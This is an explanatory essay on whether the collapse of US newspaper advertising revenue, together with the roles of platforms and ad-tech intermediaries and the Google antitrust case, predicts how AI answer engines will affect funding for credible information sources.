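# Does the collapse of news revenue predict what AI will do to trustworthy information sources?

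## How reporting is paid for, and the argument from news to AI

For most of the twentieth century, newspapers in the United States got most of their income from advertising. Local businesses paid them to reach a city's households, and that money paid for reporters. Once the internet made distribution nearly free, other firms began to sell access to the same readers, and newspapers' advertising income collapsed. Their subscription revenue stayed roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. Many economists, publishers and journalists now expect artificial intelligence to cause a similar collapse in revenue on a larger scale, damaging trustworthy sources of every kind.

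Two developments led to that expectation. The first is the answer engine, a service that retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them, so users don't have to open the pages. Perplexity is one example, and Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that usually appear above the links on its results page, serve the same purpose. The second is that machine-written text costs very little to produce, so anyone can fill a website with articles that look like reporting.

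The prediction concerns credible content, meaning information whose producer has paid to check whether it is true and is held accountable if it is false. Examples include newspaper investigations, clinical reference works, laboratory product tests and national statistics releases. Newspaper advertising never funded the last three.

### Why information is hard to sell

In an interview with the economics site ProMarket about his 2016 book on investigative journalism, the economist James Hamilton gave the example of a *Washington Post* series on shootings by the city's police, which cost the paper $400,000. That sum is the first-copy cost, the cost of producing a piece of information once, before anyone distributes a copy. It does not depend on the size of the audience. The series costs a dollar per reader if 400,000 people read it and ten cents if four million do. On the web, each additional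 reader adds almost nothing to the total cost.

With costs like these, two outlets that carry interchangeable accounts of the same event each gain by undercutting the other, until the price falls to the cost of serving one more reader. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, described it in a 2010 slide deck, *Newspaper economics Online and offline*. At a price near zero, no outlet can recover $400,000. A publisher can charge only for what others cannot easily imitate, such as specialised industry news. Varian also suggested local high school football scores, but wondered whether Twitter already provided them.

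Imitation is easy because information is a public good. One person's use of it leaves it intact for everyone else, and the producer cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. A paywall keeps non-payers away from an article but not from the facts in it. American copyright law does not protect facts, so according to Hamilton, a reporter can spend six months finding out what is happening inside a regulatory agency and see someone else reuse the result five minutes after publication. Readers also freely share what they have learned. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and his student Màxim Ventura-Bolet build on this problem and conclude that a market without public intervention will typically supply too little information.

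Publishers receive no money for much of the benefit their reporting produces. After the *Post* series, fatal shootings by Washington police fell from 12 a year to 4, and the police chief said the paper had made him change his policy. Hamilton valued the eight lives at $9 million each, the federal government's figure, subtracted $4 million for police training, and estimated a net benefit in the first year of about $150 for every dollar the *Post* had spent. (His rounded figures give closer to $170.) The series probably doesn't deserve credit for the whole fall, but even a tenth of his estimate would mean the reporting was worth far more to the city than the paper could charge for it. The eight people whose lives were saved could not have known who they were, so none of them could have paid for that benefit.

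Buyers of news also have trouble telling whether they got what they paid for. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods*, classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them before the purchase and wine by drinking it afterwards, but they cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the old part was faulty or whether the mechanic really replaced it. The 2006 paper opens with the folk advice to ask for the old part back. The reader of a story about a city's pension fund has no similar way to check the reporting.

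Economists do not all classify news as a credence good. Hamilton's earlier book, *All the News That's Fit to Sell*, lists it among experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after consuming them. For some purposes that is right, since a reader who finishes a story knows whether it was interesting. Accuracy is harder to judge, which is why *Differentiated credence goods and price competition* (Jaskold Gabszewicz and Resende, 2012) treats newspapers as credence goods. An honest outlet therefore needs a way to show that it is honest. Mechanics can offer warranties, but newspapers have relied largely on their reputations, which take years to build and which one exposed fabrication can damage. Where readers have no such signal, unchecked text can sell for the same price as checked text and costs far less to produce.

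### How advertising paid for reporting

Printed newspapers got around the payment problem by selling their readers' attention to advertisers. News is a public good (Nieman Lab 2009, drawing on Hamilton), but attention is a private one. Unlike the news, only one shop can use a given column inch of advertising, and the publisher can leave out any shop that does not pay. The American penny press, cheap papers designed to attract as many readers as possible, was selling advertising on this basis by the 1830s.

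Varian's breakdown of newspaper accounts gives a sense of the proportions.

| Share of revenue | |
|---|---|
| **Income** | |
| Retail advertising | 40% |
| Classified advertising | 32% |
| National advertising | 8% |
| Newsstand sales and subscriptions | 20% |
| **Spending** | |
| Production, raw materials and distribution | 52% |
| Editorial | 14% |
| Promotion and administration | 21% |

Readers' payments made up 20% of revenue, which did not cover even printing and delivery. Advertisers paid for the rest of that and for the newsroom. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, in which the profit from one product, advertising space, pays for another, reporting. Some sections of the paper also subsidized others. Varian wrote in his slides that newspapers "never made money from news". They made it from the business, motoring, travel, property and home-and-garden pages, because advertisers know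 what to offer someone who is reading about cars but not someone who is reading about an earthquake.

Editorial spending is one part of first-copy cost, which is everything a publisher must spend before the first copy is printed. *Newspapers and Magazines* (Chandra and Kaiser, 2016) cites older research that put first-copy costs at 40% to 50% of a newspaper's total production costs. A fixed cost of that size favours whichever paper can spread it over the most readers. Advertising added to this advantage, because advertisers preferred the paper with more readers, and readers looking for a job or a flat preferred the paper with more advertisements, so an increase in either could bring in more of the other. Most American cities ended up with one or two daily newspapers, and local papers could charge monopoly rates for classified listings.

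Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026), in *What do news readers want?*, argue that profits from local advertising monopolies let newspapers invest more in reporting, as a public service, than commercial motives alone would have justified. Advertising also made newspapers less dependent on political parties, which had financed much of the nineteenth-century press. Chandra and Kaiser report that 89% of urban American dailies had a party affiliation in 1870, while by 1920 about 62% claimed to be independent. Cheaper newsprint and faster presses explain part of the change, because they made mass readership possible, and a newspaper that wanted one had to avoid offending half its potential readers. But research they review also found that in the 1880s independent papers were more common where the advertising market was growing faster.

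Advertisers paid to reach readers, not to support the truth, but their money funded good reporting as long as it attracted readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this arrangement a "peculiar, but workable" solution to the public-good problem. They add that Rupert Murdoch partly spoiled it well before the internet did, by showing that entertainment attracted more readers than informative news.

### The argument in five premises

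The prediction about AI takes this history as its starting point. Its proponents rarely set it out in full, and they differ over details, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Income tied to the control of distribution paid for credible content. A newspaper owned the presses and the delivery routes into a city's homes, and advertisers who wanted to reach those homes had few other ways in.
2. Intermediaries took that income. Search engines and social networks are attention intermediaries: they stand between readers and sources, decide who gets the visit, and sell advertising of their own. Ad-tech intermediaries, which match advertisers with space on other companies' pages, take a fee out of what the publisher earns.
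3. With less income, publishers produced less credible content.
4. AI companies take the remaining visits and make imitations cheap. An answer engine removes much of the need for a referral, that is, a visit that reaches a site by a link on another service. The same technology produces text that resembles reporting at almost no cost.
5. No other income fills the gap. Subscriptions, donations, public money and payments from AI companies together fall short of what producers lose.

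Therefore the supply of credible content will shrink.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about the past, and historical evidence can settle much of them. Premise 5 is a forecast and probably the hardest to defend, since one must rule out every substitute, including ones nobody has tried yet.

The fourth premise combines two processes that can occur separately. Lost visits reduce a producer's income, while cheap imitations make it harder for buyers to tell checked information from unchecked, which they already struggle to do. A newsletter that relies on subscriptions and gets few visitors from search would lose little if referrals fell, but it could still suffer if readers stopped believing that anyone checks anything. It could also gain if they became more willing to pay for a name they trust. The conclusion also combines two claims, because "shrink" can refer to the amount of credible content or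 to its share of everything published. A large increase in cheap text lowers the share even if no reporter loses a job. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect both to fall without adequate regulation.

### Who expects what

The most formal version of the prediction is a mathematical model by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, in which AI diverts visits from producers and makes falsehood cheaper relative to truth. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the work extends a paradox he published with Sanford Grossman in 1980: if market prices already reflect all available information, nobody has a reason to pay for collecting it. In a newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), the two economists stress that AI could do this damage without being superintelligent, if it is good enough to destroy human producers' incentives but not yet good enough to do their investigating for them.

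On the news industry's side, Brookings' *Can journalism survive AI?* (2024), by the director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, blames a few technology companies for wrecking journalism's business models and says AI is now "doing it again." Matt Pearce, in *Who really pays to produce information?*, compares journalists to honeybees and AI to a robot that delivers honey faster by smashing the hives. Pearce, a former *Los Angeles Times* reporter who led a journalists' union, wants public subsidies for reporting and is working on one such proposal in California.

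Google expects a milder effect and says AI search still sends useful visits to websites. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*, reported that the company tried again in June 2026 to calm publishers' fears about lost traffic. Later that month, Google made a partial concession on payment. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reported that it was exploring new kinds of AI partnership.

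Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, accepts that the current business model is dying but thinks the market for what journalists do may grow. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Fang argues that AI can make a municipal budget or a public health study understandable to millions of people who could never have used one, and that newsrooms could sell verification and analysis as separate products. Fang warns that publishers may well miss this opportunity.

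### When a past case can predict a new one

Fang also objects to the comparison because he or she considers the mechanisms fundamentally different: a platform ranked articles and passed them on, whereas an AI system takes an article apart and composes an answer from the pieces. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes the change as another round of unbundling, in which AI splits the article into separate facts and comments, as the web split the newspaper into separate articles.

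A difference like this matters if it means that different mechanisms are at work in the past and present cases. A past case supports a forecast when the mechanism is the same, while a similar outcome or complaint is weak evidence. American newspapers lost 28% of their advertising revenue between 1929 and 1941, according to Chandra and Kaiser, and publishers accused radio stations of copying their stories. This resembles the present, but most of those years fell in the Great Depression, which itself reduced advertising, and newspaper circulation kept growing, though more slowly, until television arrived. Someone who blamed the lost revenue on copying and predicted the end of newspapers would have been wrong.

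Magazines and newspapers both sold print advertising and both faced the internet, but with different results. Chandra and Kaiser found in 2016 that American magazines' circulation and advertising revenue had stayed relatively strong over two decades in which newspapers' had plunged. Their explanation is that magazines had always competed nationally, while many newspapers had a local market to themselves until the internet brought in rivals from everywhere. Knowing only that a print business faced the internet would not have been enough to predict either result.

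The argument from news applies to AI only if the source earns its money from visits, or from something else an answer engine can take away, the AI service actually takes it away, and the producer has no good way to charge for the use. Fang's difference does not affect these conditions if the reader stays away from the publisher's page in both cases, but another difference may. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), based on interviews with 34 people from the news and technology industries, points out that Meta could say it did not need news on Facebook, whereas companies selling up-to-date AI answers plainly do need it. Those companies may therefore end up paying for news, which would weaken the fifth premise.

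The test also limits how far the argument applies beyond news. In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, a comment on Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's paper, the economist Wei Li (2025) observed that attention largely finances news, while patents, licences, subscriptions and grants support research. Li asked them to state the conditions under which results for one market apply to the other. Li thought the two could converge if AI became the default way of looking things up and weakened producers' ability to charge. However, a statistics office funded by a government grant loses no income when a chatbot quotes its figures, unless the government starts to consider visits when it sets the grant.

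## Which newspaper revenue collapsed and which did not

US newspapers lost most of their advertising revenue but not their revenue from readers, although a common account of the industry's decline is that advertisers moved online and readers stopped paying for what they could get free. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) puts advertising revenue at $49.4 billion in 2005, its peak before adjusting for inflation, and at $9.8 billion in 2022. Over the same years, circulation revenue, which readers pay for subscriptions and single copies, rose from $10.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

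| US newspaper revenue, $ billion, not adjusted for inflation | Advertising | Circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 48.7 | 10.5 |
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 |
| 2012 | 25.3 | 10.4 |
| 2016 | 18.3 | 10.9 |
| 2020 | 9.6 | 11.1 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 |

Between 2005 and 2022, advertising revenue fell by 80% while circulation revenue grew by 8%. The extra $0.9 billion a year from readers replaced about 2% of the $39.7 billion a year lost in advertising.

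Newspapers' revenue from readers was flat only before adjusting for inflation. The US consumer price index averaged 195.3 in 2005 and 292.7 in 2022, a rise of about 50%, so what readers paid in 2022 was worth about 28% less than what they paid in 2005. In 2022 dollars, annual reader revenue fell by about $4.5 billion and annual advertising revenue by $64 billion, so advertising still accounts for more than nine-tenths of the loss.

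Newspapers had been losing readers for two decades before their advertising revenue collapsed. Weekday circulation peaked at 63.3 million copies in 1984 and was 16% lower by 2005, yet advertising revenue more than doubled over the same period. A paper with a local monopoly could charge advertisers more for a smaller audience. Advertising revenue then fell by 44% from 2006 to 2009. The recession explains some of that drop, but the revenue did not return when the economy recovered.

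Publishers also charged their remaining readers more. Weekday circulation fell by 29% between 2005 and 2015, while circulation revenue barely changed. Revenue per weekday copy therefore rose by about 43%, roughly twice the rate of inflation.

### How reliable the figures are

The revenue totals up to 2012 come from the publishers' trade body, then called the Newspaper Association of America. For later years, Pew took the percentage change in revenue at publicly traded newspaper companies and applied it to the previous year's total. By 2022 only four such companies were left, with about 300 daily papers among them. One was the New York Times Company, whose subscription income was growing fast. Pew's method attributes some of that growth to papers that had none, so the 8% rise probably overstates revenue growth at the typical newspaper.

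Official statistics can be used to check Pew's total, but not its split between readers and advertisers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Newspaper Publishers, All Establishments, Employer Firms* gives $49.4 billion for 2005, well below the $60.2 billion total of Pew's advertising and circulation figures. But from 2005 to 2013 the two series fell by similar amounts, 42% and 43%. After that they diverge. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Service Annual Survey Shows Continuing Decline in Print Publishing Revenue* (2022) reports a fall of 52% between 2002 and 2020, while Pew's figures imply about 63%. The listed chains may have shrunk faster than the rest of the industry. Publishers' other income, such as fees for printing other companies' papers, may also have held up better than advertising and circulation.

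Pew's series ended with 2022. The best official figures since then come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Information*, which values newspaper publishers' output at $23.3 billion in 2022, $22.9 billion in 2023 and $22.5 billion in 2024. Output fell much more slowly over this period than in the years after 2005, though the figures do not separate advertising from readers' payments. For 2026, industry analysts project a fall in newspaper revenue of about 5%, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), an article from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. The article attributes the fall mainly to the continuing decline in print advertising and slower growth in digital income.

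### Three kinds of advertising, three reasons for leaving

Newspapers sold several kinds of advertising. The main ones, according to an article in The Spokesman-Review, a daily in Washington State, were help-wanted and property notices and the many full-page ads that shops bought. National brands bought a smaller share. The trade association's figures for print advertising show how unevenly these three kinds declined.

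| Print advertising, $ billion | 2005 | 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local retail | 22.2 | 14.2 | 36% |
| Classified | 17.3 | 6.2 | 64% |
| National | 7.9 | 4.4 | 44% |

Classified advertising fell the most and made up about half of the total loss in those four years. The recession hurt it badly because employers were not hiring and houses were not selling, but it had already slipped from $19.6 billion in 2000. Websites were also better than printed columns for finding a flat, because they could sort flats by price and street, show photographs and remove the ones that had gone. Craigslist, the best-known listings site, charged nothing for most notices. People had placed notices in the paper because everyone in town saw it, not because they cared about the news, so a listings site with enough buyers and sellers could attract notices without employing reporters.

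Retail advertising declined more slowly and for more reasons. Many department stores, which had been among newspapers' best customers, merged or closed. Some of the chains that replaced them, especially Walmart, relied on permanently low prices and had less need to advertise weekly specials. Shoppers then began to buy online from companies with no local stores to promote. The remaining shops could advertise on search engines and social networks to people in one postcode or people looking for a particular product. Falling circulation also made newspaper advertisements less useful to shops, because they reached fewer people in the city.

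National advertisers, such as airlines, banks and carmakers, had never depended on the local paper because they could always reach the same households through television and magazines. Automated advertising exchanges on the web then let them follow a newspaper's readers to other sites and advertise to them there for less money.

Newspapers' revenue from digital advertising hardly changed between 2011 and 2022. Digital's share of newspaper advertising revenue rose from 17% to 48% at the listed companies that reported it. Applied to Pew's totals, those shares come to about $4.6 billion in 2011 and $4.7 billion in 2022. The share grew because print advertising fell from about $22 billion to $5 billion.

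The argument's second premise, that intermediaries took newspapers' income, is therefore only partly right. It fits much of the retail and national advertising revenue, but not the classified revenue. Listings sites sell a better version of the classified ads that newspapers used to sell alongside the news, and they do so without using newspapers' work or coming between newspapers and their readers. Newspapers would have lost most of their classified revenue even if no search engine had ever shown a headline.

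### Who earns the subscription money

The total that readers pay has held steady, but which newspapers receive the money has changed greatly. Pew's main estimate of weekday print and digital circulation in 2022 is 20.9 million, down 8% from the year before. That estimate relies on an auditing body to which the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* do not fully report their digital sales. When Pew added the two papers' own subscription figures, the estimate became 43.0 million, up 12% from the year before.

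The gap of 22 million is so wide because Pew applies the growth rate of the papers in its sample to the whole industry, year after year. Both estimates start at 34.7 million in 2016, and by 2022 the one without the two papers had fallen by 40% and the one with them had risen by 24%. The gap is not a count of the two papers' subscribers, since the *Times* has fewer than 14 million even now. The larger estimate is also a poor count of subscribers, but it does show that two companies were growing fast enough to reverse the trend for the whole industry.

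The *Times* has kept growing. It had 13.76 million subscribers at the end of the third quarter of 2026, all but 540,000 of them digital-only (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million that quarter, 14.6% more than a year earlier (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). Revenue per digital subscriber rose by only 1.4%, so nearly all the growth came from new customers. A year at that rate would bring in about $1.7 billion, which is about 4% of what the industry as a whole lost in annual advertising.

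Some of those customers subscribe only to the company's games, recipes, product reviews or sports site, and do not pay for news. To that extent, the *Times* now subsidizes its news with revenue from other products, as it once did with revenue from car advertisements.

The *New York Times*'s total revenue for the third quarter rose 9.7% to $768.5 million, according to Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów* (2026). In the same quarter, revenue at USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, fell 7.4% to $519.2 million, and the company announced $100 million in annual cost cuts, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026). USA Today Co. has less revenue than the *Times* even though it owns far more titles, including *USA Today* and many local dailies.

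Few people pay for news online, so most papers are competing for a small group of paying readers. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 18% of people across 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the previous year, as had 20% of people in the United States. Both figures have changed little in recent years.

First-copy costs explain much of the concentration, because a national paper can spread them over anyone who reads English, while a local paper has to recover them from one area. In an imaginary county with 40,000 adults, where one in five pays for online news and a quarter of those choose the local paper, the paper has 2,000 subscribers. At $10 a month, that is $240,000 a year, enough to pay perhaps three or four reporters, with nothing left for an editor, a website or an office. The old local paper could survive on so few subscribers because it had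 advertising. Distance also gave the print edition some protection from national competitors, since few households in a small town could get the *New York Times* delivered each morning. Online, the two papers are equally easy to reach and often cost about the same.

### Local closures

In its latest count, Medill's Local News Initiative reports 170 newspaper closures in the United States between July 2025 and August 2026, which gives a sense of what happened to papers that could not make this change. About 5,400 papers remain, 40% fewer than the nearly 9,000 in 2004. No local source of news remains in 238 counties, 26 more than a year earlier and the largest annual increase in at least five years.

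Medill's previous report counted 136 closures in a year, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism institute in Florida. The new count appears to cover 14 months. Scaled to 12 months, it is about 146, an increase of 7%. The Initiative's description of a stream of closures turning into a "raging river" is therefore too strong for the closures themselves.

Lost advertising did not directly cause every closure. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% over the past year, about five times the general rate of inflation, and by April the country had a single newsprint producer left. Some owners retired and could not find a buyer, and some papers merged with a neighbour. But the loss of advertising removed the margin that once let a small paper survive a bad year. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects an "enormous number of failures" if there is a recession.

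The count of closures also leaves out papers that survive in name only. The *Southern Illinoisan* still publishes online every day, but it has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Meanwhile, some 300 local outlets, most of them digital, have opened in the past five years, enough to replace about two years of closures at the current pace.

Larger papers are also still losing print readers. *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026) found that only one of the 50 largest audited American newspapers increased its average daily print circulation in the year to March 2026. It was the *Villages Daily Sun*, which serves a retirement community in Florida.

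### Britain and Norway

British newspapers, like American ones, lost advertising revenue faster than revenue from readers. The Cairncross Review, an inquiry commissioned by the British government, reported in 2019 that print advertising revenue had fallen by 69% between 2007 and 2017. Sales of printed papers fell by about half, and publishers raised cover prices to make up for some of that loss.

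In Norway, a newspaper company kept its classified revenue by winning the market for online listings. Schibsted, the publisher of *Aftenposten* and *VG*, launched the site Finn.no in 2000 with several regional papers, and it became the country's main marketplace for cars, homes and jobs. For years Schibsted owned both the newspapers and the business that had replaced their classified pages. In 2024 it sold the newspapers to its largest shareholder, a trust, and kept the marketplaces, which did not need a newsroom.

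Norwegians are also far more likely than Americans to pay for news. In 2025, the Reuters Institute found that 42% of Norwegians did so, the highest share in its survey. In 2021, it found that 57% of Norwegian digital subscribers paid for a local or regional title, compared with 23% in the United States. Norway has conditions that most countries lack, including direct public subsidies for newspapers, an exemption from value-added tax and a long habit of subscribing to the local paper. Still, technology alone does not explain why American subscriptions are concentrated in a few national titles.

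The American decline is not typical of the world either. WAN-IFRA, the international publishers' association, estimates that news publishers worldwide earned $125.7 billion in 2025, almost exactly as much as the year before (Tobitt, 2026, *Global news industry revenue level in 2025 as publishers diversify beyond print*). That is a small loss after inflation, and the total is a poor guide to any one country.

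### The loss that can serve as a precedent

The newspaper case is therefore evidence about the loss of a cross-subsidy. Readers kept paying roughly the same amount in cash, but a growing share went to a few large titles. The closest parallels for AI are sources that give their information away and depend on revenue from visits, such as free news sites and advice pages.

Steady circulation revenue does not show, though, that subscriptions are safe from AI. Between 2005 and 2022 a search engine could show a headline and a sentence or two, and a reader who wanted the rest of a paywalled article still had to pay the publisher. An answer engine that supplies the substance of the article competes with the subscription too. Newspapers have not faced this on a large scale before, so we cannot learn from their accounts how many subscribers would keep paying.

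## How platforms and ad-tech firms took the advertising money

Two kinds of firm, often treated as one, took money that advertisers once paid to newspapers. Attention intermediaries such as Facebook draw readers' time away from a newspaper, which then loses the whole ad sale. Ad-tech intermediaries take a share of the price when a newspaper sells its own ad space through them.

Google is both a platform and an ad-tech firm, which is one reason people confuse the two. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $224.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2022. About $192 billion of that came from ads on Google's own services, chiefly search and YouTube. The other $33 billion came from ads on other companies' sites and apps, and Google passed much of it on to their owners. Most of Google's advertising revenue therefore did not come from fees on newspapers' ad sales.

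### One dollar through an automated sale

A newspaper's site uses an ad server, which is software that decides which ad fills each space on a page. When a reader opens an article, the ad server checks whether the newspaper has already sold the space directly to an advertiser. If not, a selling tool offers the space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange runs an auction and sends a description of the page and the reader to buying tools, which bid on behalf of thousands of advertisers. The highest bidder's ad appears, usually before the article finishes loading. The industry calls this programmatic advertising. Many companies now run the selling tool and the exchange as one product.

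An advertiser's money passes through a chain of firms before it reaches the publisher, and most of them keep some of it. The most detailed public account of this is the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), which the accounting firm PwC carried out for ISBA, the trade body of British advertisers.

| Who takes it | Share of the advertiser's spending | Left of one dollar |
|---|---|---|
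| Advertising agency | 7% | 93 cents |
| Buying tool | 8% | 85 cents |
| Buyer's other technology (data, ad checking) | 10% | 75 cents |
| Unexplained | 15% | 60 cents |
| Selling tool | 8% | 52 cents |
| Seller's other technology | 1% | 51 cents |

The unexplained 15% is the difference between the winning bids recorded by buying tools and the revenue recorded by selling tools. The two often did not match, and PwC could not tell why. Possible causes include hidden fees, firms reselling the ad space to each other, currency conversion and data errors. The gap ranged from zero to 86% across individual supply chains.

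Publishers and politicians often quote the 51% figure, but it is a shaky average. PwC observed 267 million ads over eleven weeks and could trace only 31 million of them, or 12%, from one end to the other. It then gave equal weight to each of 290 supply chains, however much money passed through them. Eleven of the twelve publishers in the study received more than 51% of what advertisers spent with them, and the simple average across the twelve is about 58%. On the other hand, these were some of Britain's best-known advertisers and publishers, and PwC expected the rest of the market to look worse. (Two of the twelve "publishers" were Autotrader and Rightmove, which sell the car and property listings that newspapers used to print.)

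ISBA and PwC repeated the study over nine months of 2022. Publishers' share rose to 65%, and the unexplained share fell to 3% (Cross-Kovoor, 2023, *Programmatic Advertising’s “Unknown Delta” Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study*). The two changes are nearly the same size, so better records may account for much of the rise in publishers' share.

An American audit produced a lower figure, but it measures something different. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) followed $123 million of spending by 21 companies and found in 2023 that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying tool effectively reached a consumer. Fees took 29 cents. The other 35 cents paid for ads that nobody could see, that bots loaded, whose visibility nobody could measure, or that ran on sites that exist only to carry advertising. Subtracting the fees leaves about 71 cents that went to website owners,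 though often for sites an advertiser would not have chosen. The ANA's follow-up at the end of 2024 found that the amount effectively reaching consumers had risen to about 44 cents.

Fees on this scale are large for a publisher but cannot explain the collapse in newspaper revenue. If all of the $4.7 billion that American newspapers received from digital advertising in 2022 had come through chains that kept 49% of the advertiser's money, the intermediaries would have taken about $4.5 billion. That is a ninth of the $39.7 billion fall in newspapers' annual advertising revenue since 2005. If publishers kept 65%, the fees would be $2.5 billion, or about 6% of the fall. Both estimates are too high, because newspapers sell some of their space directly and somebody has to be paid for running the auctions.

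### Following the reader to a cheaper page

Automated selling can also lower the price of a newspaper's ad space, a loss that does not show up as a fee. In print, a carmaker that wanted to reach readers of a city paper's motoring pages had to buy space there. Online, it can reach the same people on other sites.

Ad-tech firms usually track readers with a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the reader's browser. When someone opens a review of family cars on a newspaper's site, an ad-tech firm's code on the page stores a cookie with an identifying number, and the firm records what the person reads under that number. The next day the same person opens a free puzzle site that carries the same firm's code. The browser sends back the number, the ad exchange passes it to the buying tools, and a carmaker bids for space on the puzzle site because of what the person read in the newspaper.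 Some browsers now block these cookies, and ad-tech firms have turned to email addresses and other identifiers.

A made-up example shows how this affects the newspaper's income. For the carmaker, showing these readers its ad a thousand times is worth $10 on the newspaper's page and $7 on the puzzle site, where people give it less attention. Each month, the newspaper can show the ad a million times and spends $6,000 on its motoring coverage.

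- *Without tracking*, the newspaper is the only way to find these readers. It can charge up to $10 per thousand showings and collect $10,000, which leaves $4,000 for other reporting.
- *With tracking*, the puzzle site offers the same people for $1 per thousand. The carmaker comes out $6 ahead on each thousand there, so it will stay with the newspaper only at a price of $4 or less. The newspaper collects $4,000 and loses $2,000 on its motoring coverage.

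People who read a newspaper's car review are worth as much to a carmaker as they were before, but any site they visit can now sell their attention without copying the review. Only the newspaper pays to produce the coverage that attracted them, so the old system of using advertising revenue to subsidize reporting breaks down.

In ISBA's British study, each company's ads appeared on an average of 40,524 websites, most of them non-premium. Only 19% of the ads went to the twelve publishers taking part.

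Tracking also benefits publishers, since advertisers bid more for space when they know who will see the ad, but the size of the benefit is disputed. In 2019 Google switched off cookies for a random part of the traffic to 500 large publishers and reported that their revenue from that traffic fell by 52% on average, and by 62% for news sites. In the same year Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of ad sales at one large American media company and found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%. Google ran a true experiment, but it had a commercial interest in the result.

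Neither study shows whether newspapers would be better off if nobody could track readers, because in both, most other readers remained trackable and advertisers could move their money to them. Under a general ban they could not, and some would go back to choosing pages by their content. Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, gave up cookies on its own in January 2020 and sold ads based on page content instead. Its digital revenue over the next two months was well above the year before. But Ster had also cut out many of the intermediaries, and advertisers already know a national broadcaster, so a local paper might not do as well.

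### The case against Google's ad-tech business

Many publishers had little choice about which firms took the fees. In January 2023 the US government and a group of states sued Google for monopolising the technology that websites use to sell ads, and the case went to a 15-day trial in September 2024 (Department of Justice, 2025). Witnesses from Gannett and News Corp, two of the largest newspaper owners, testified that they had no real alternative to Google's tools (Associated Press, *Google’s digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*).

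On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the worldwide markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges for display advertising on the open web. She also found that it had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. The tie worked because many advertisers bought through Google, and a publisher that wanted their live bids from AdX had to use DFP. According to figures from her opinion in EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, AdX kept its fee at 20% for more than a decade. In a competitive market, a rival would probably have forced that fee down. The same article gives a calculation from the opinion that Google's ad server handled 91% of open-web display impressions worldwide in 2022.

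Google also wrote auction rules that favoured its own exchange. "First Look" let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could compete for it, and "Last Look" let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. Some publishers had set a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors to encourage competition, but Google's later "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped this. These rules could cost publishers money that no breakdown of fees would show, because they affect how high the bidding goes.

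The government lost one claim, about the networks that serve advertisers. Google said it had won half the case and would appeal the other half, and that publishers choose its tools because they are "simple, affordable and effective" (PYMNTS's *Google to Appeal Ruling in Advertising Technology Case*).

The government wanted Google to sell AdX. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order the sale and told Google to change its conduct instead. Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, free software that lets a publisher invite bids from several exchanges at once, and AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers. Google must also share more data and stop favouring its own products in bidding. The order will apply worldwide for six years under an independent monitor. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief" but said it was still considering its options.

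Montoya (2026) takes a much more critical view in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Judge Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and faulted the government for not having a buyer ready, although possible buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Montoya also notes that she gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced one unfair rule with another whenever customers objected. That history gives good reason to doubt a remedy that depends on Google following new rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the European Commission looked at the same conduct and concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it.

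The final terms were still unsettled in October 2026. On October 2, the two sides filed a draft judgment that included their competing wordings. The government wanted Google to open its ad exchange to rivals within six months, and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to two years.

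The order will make only a small difference to newspapers. It covers display ads on the open web but not search ads, social media or apps, where platforms earn most of their money. The government did not ask for compensation for publishers. If fees fall and auctions become fairer, newspapers will keep more of the money from each ad they sell, but carmakers will still be able to advertise to newspaper readers on the puzzle site.

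### What happened when news left the aggregators

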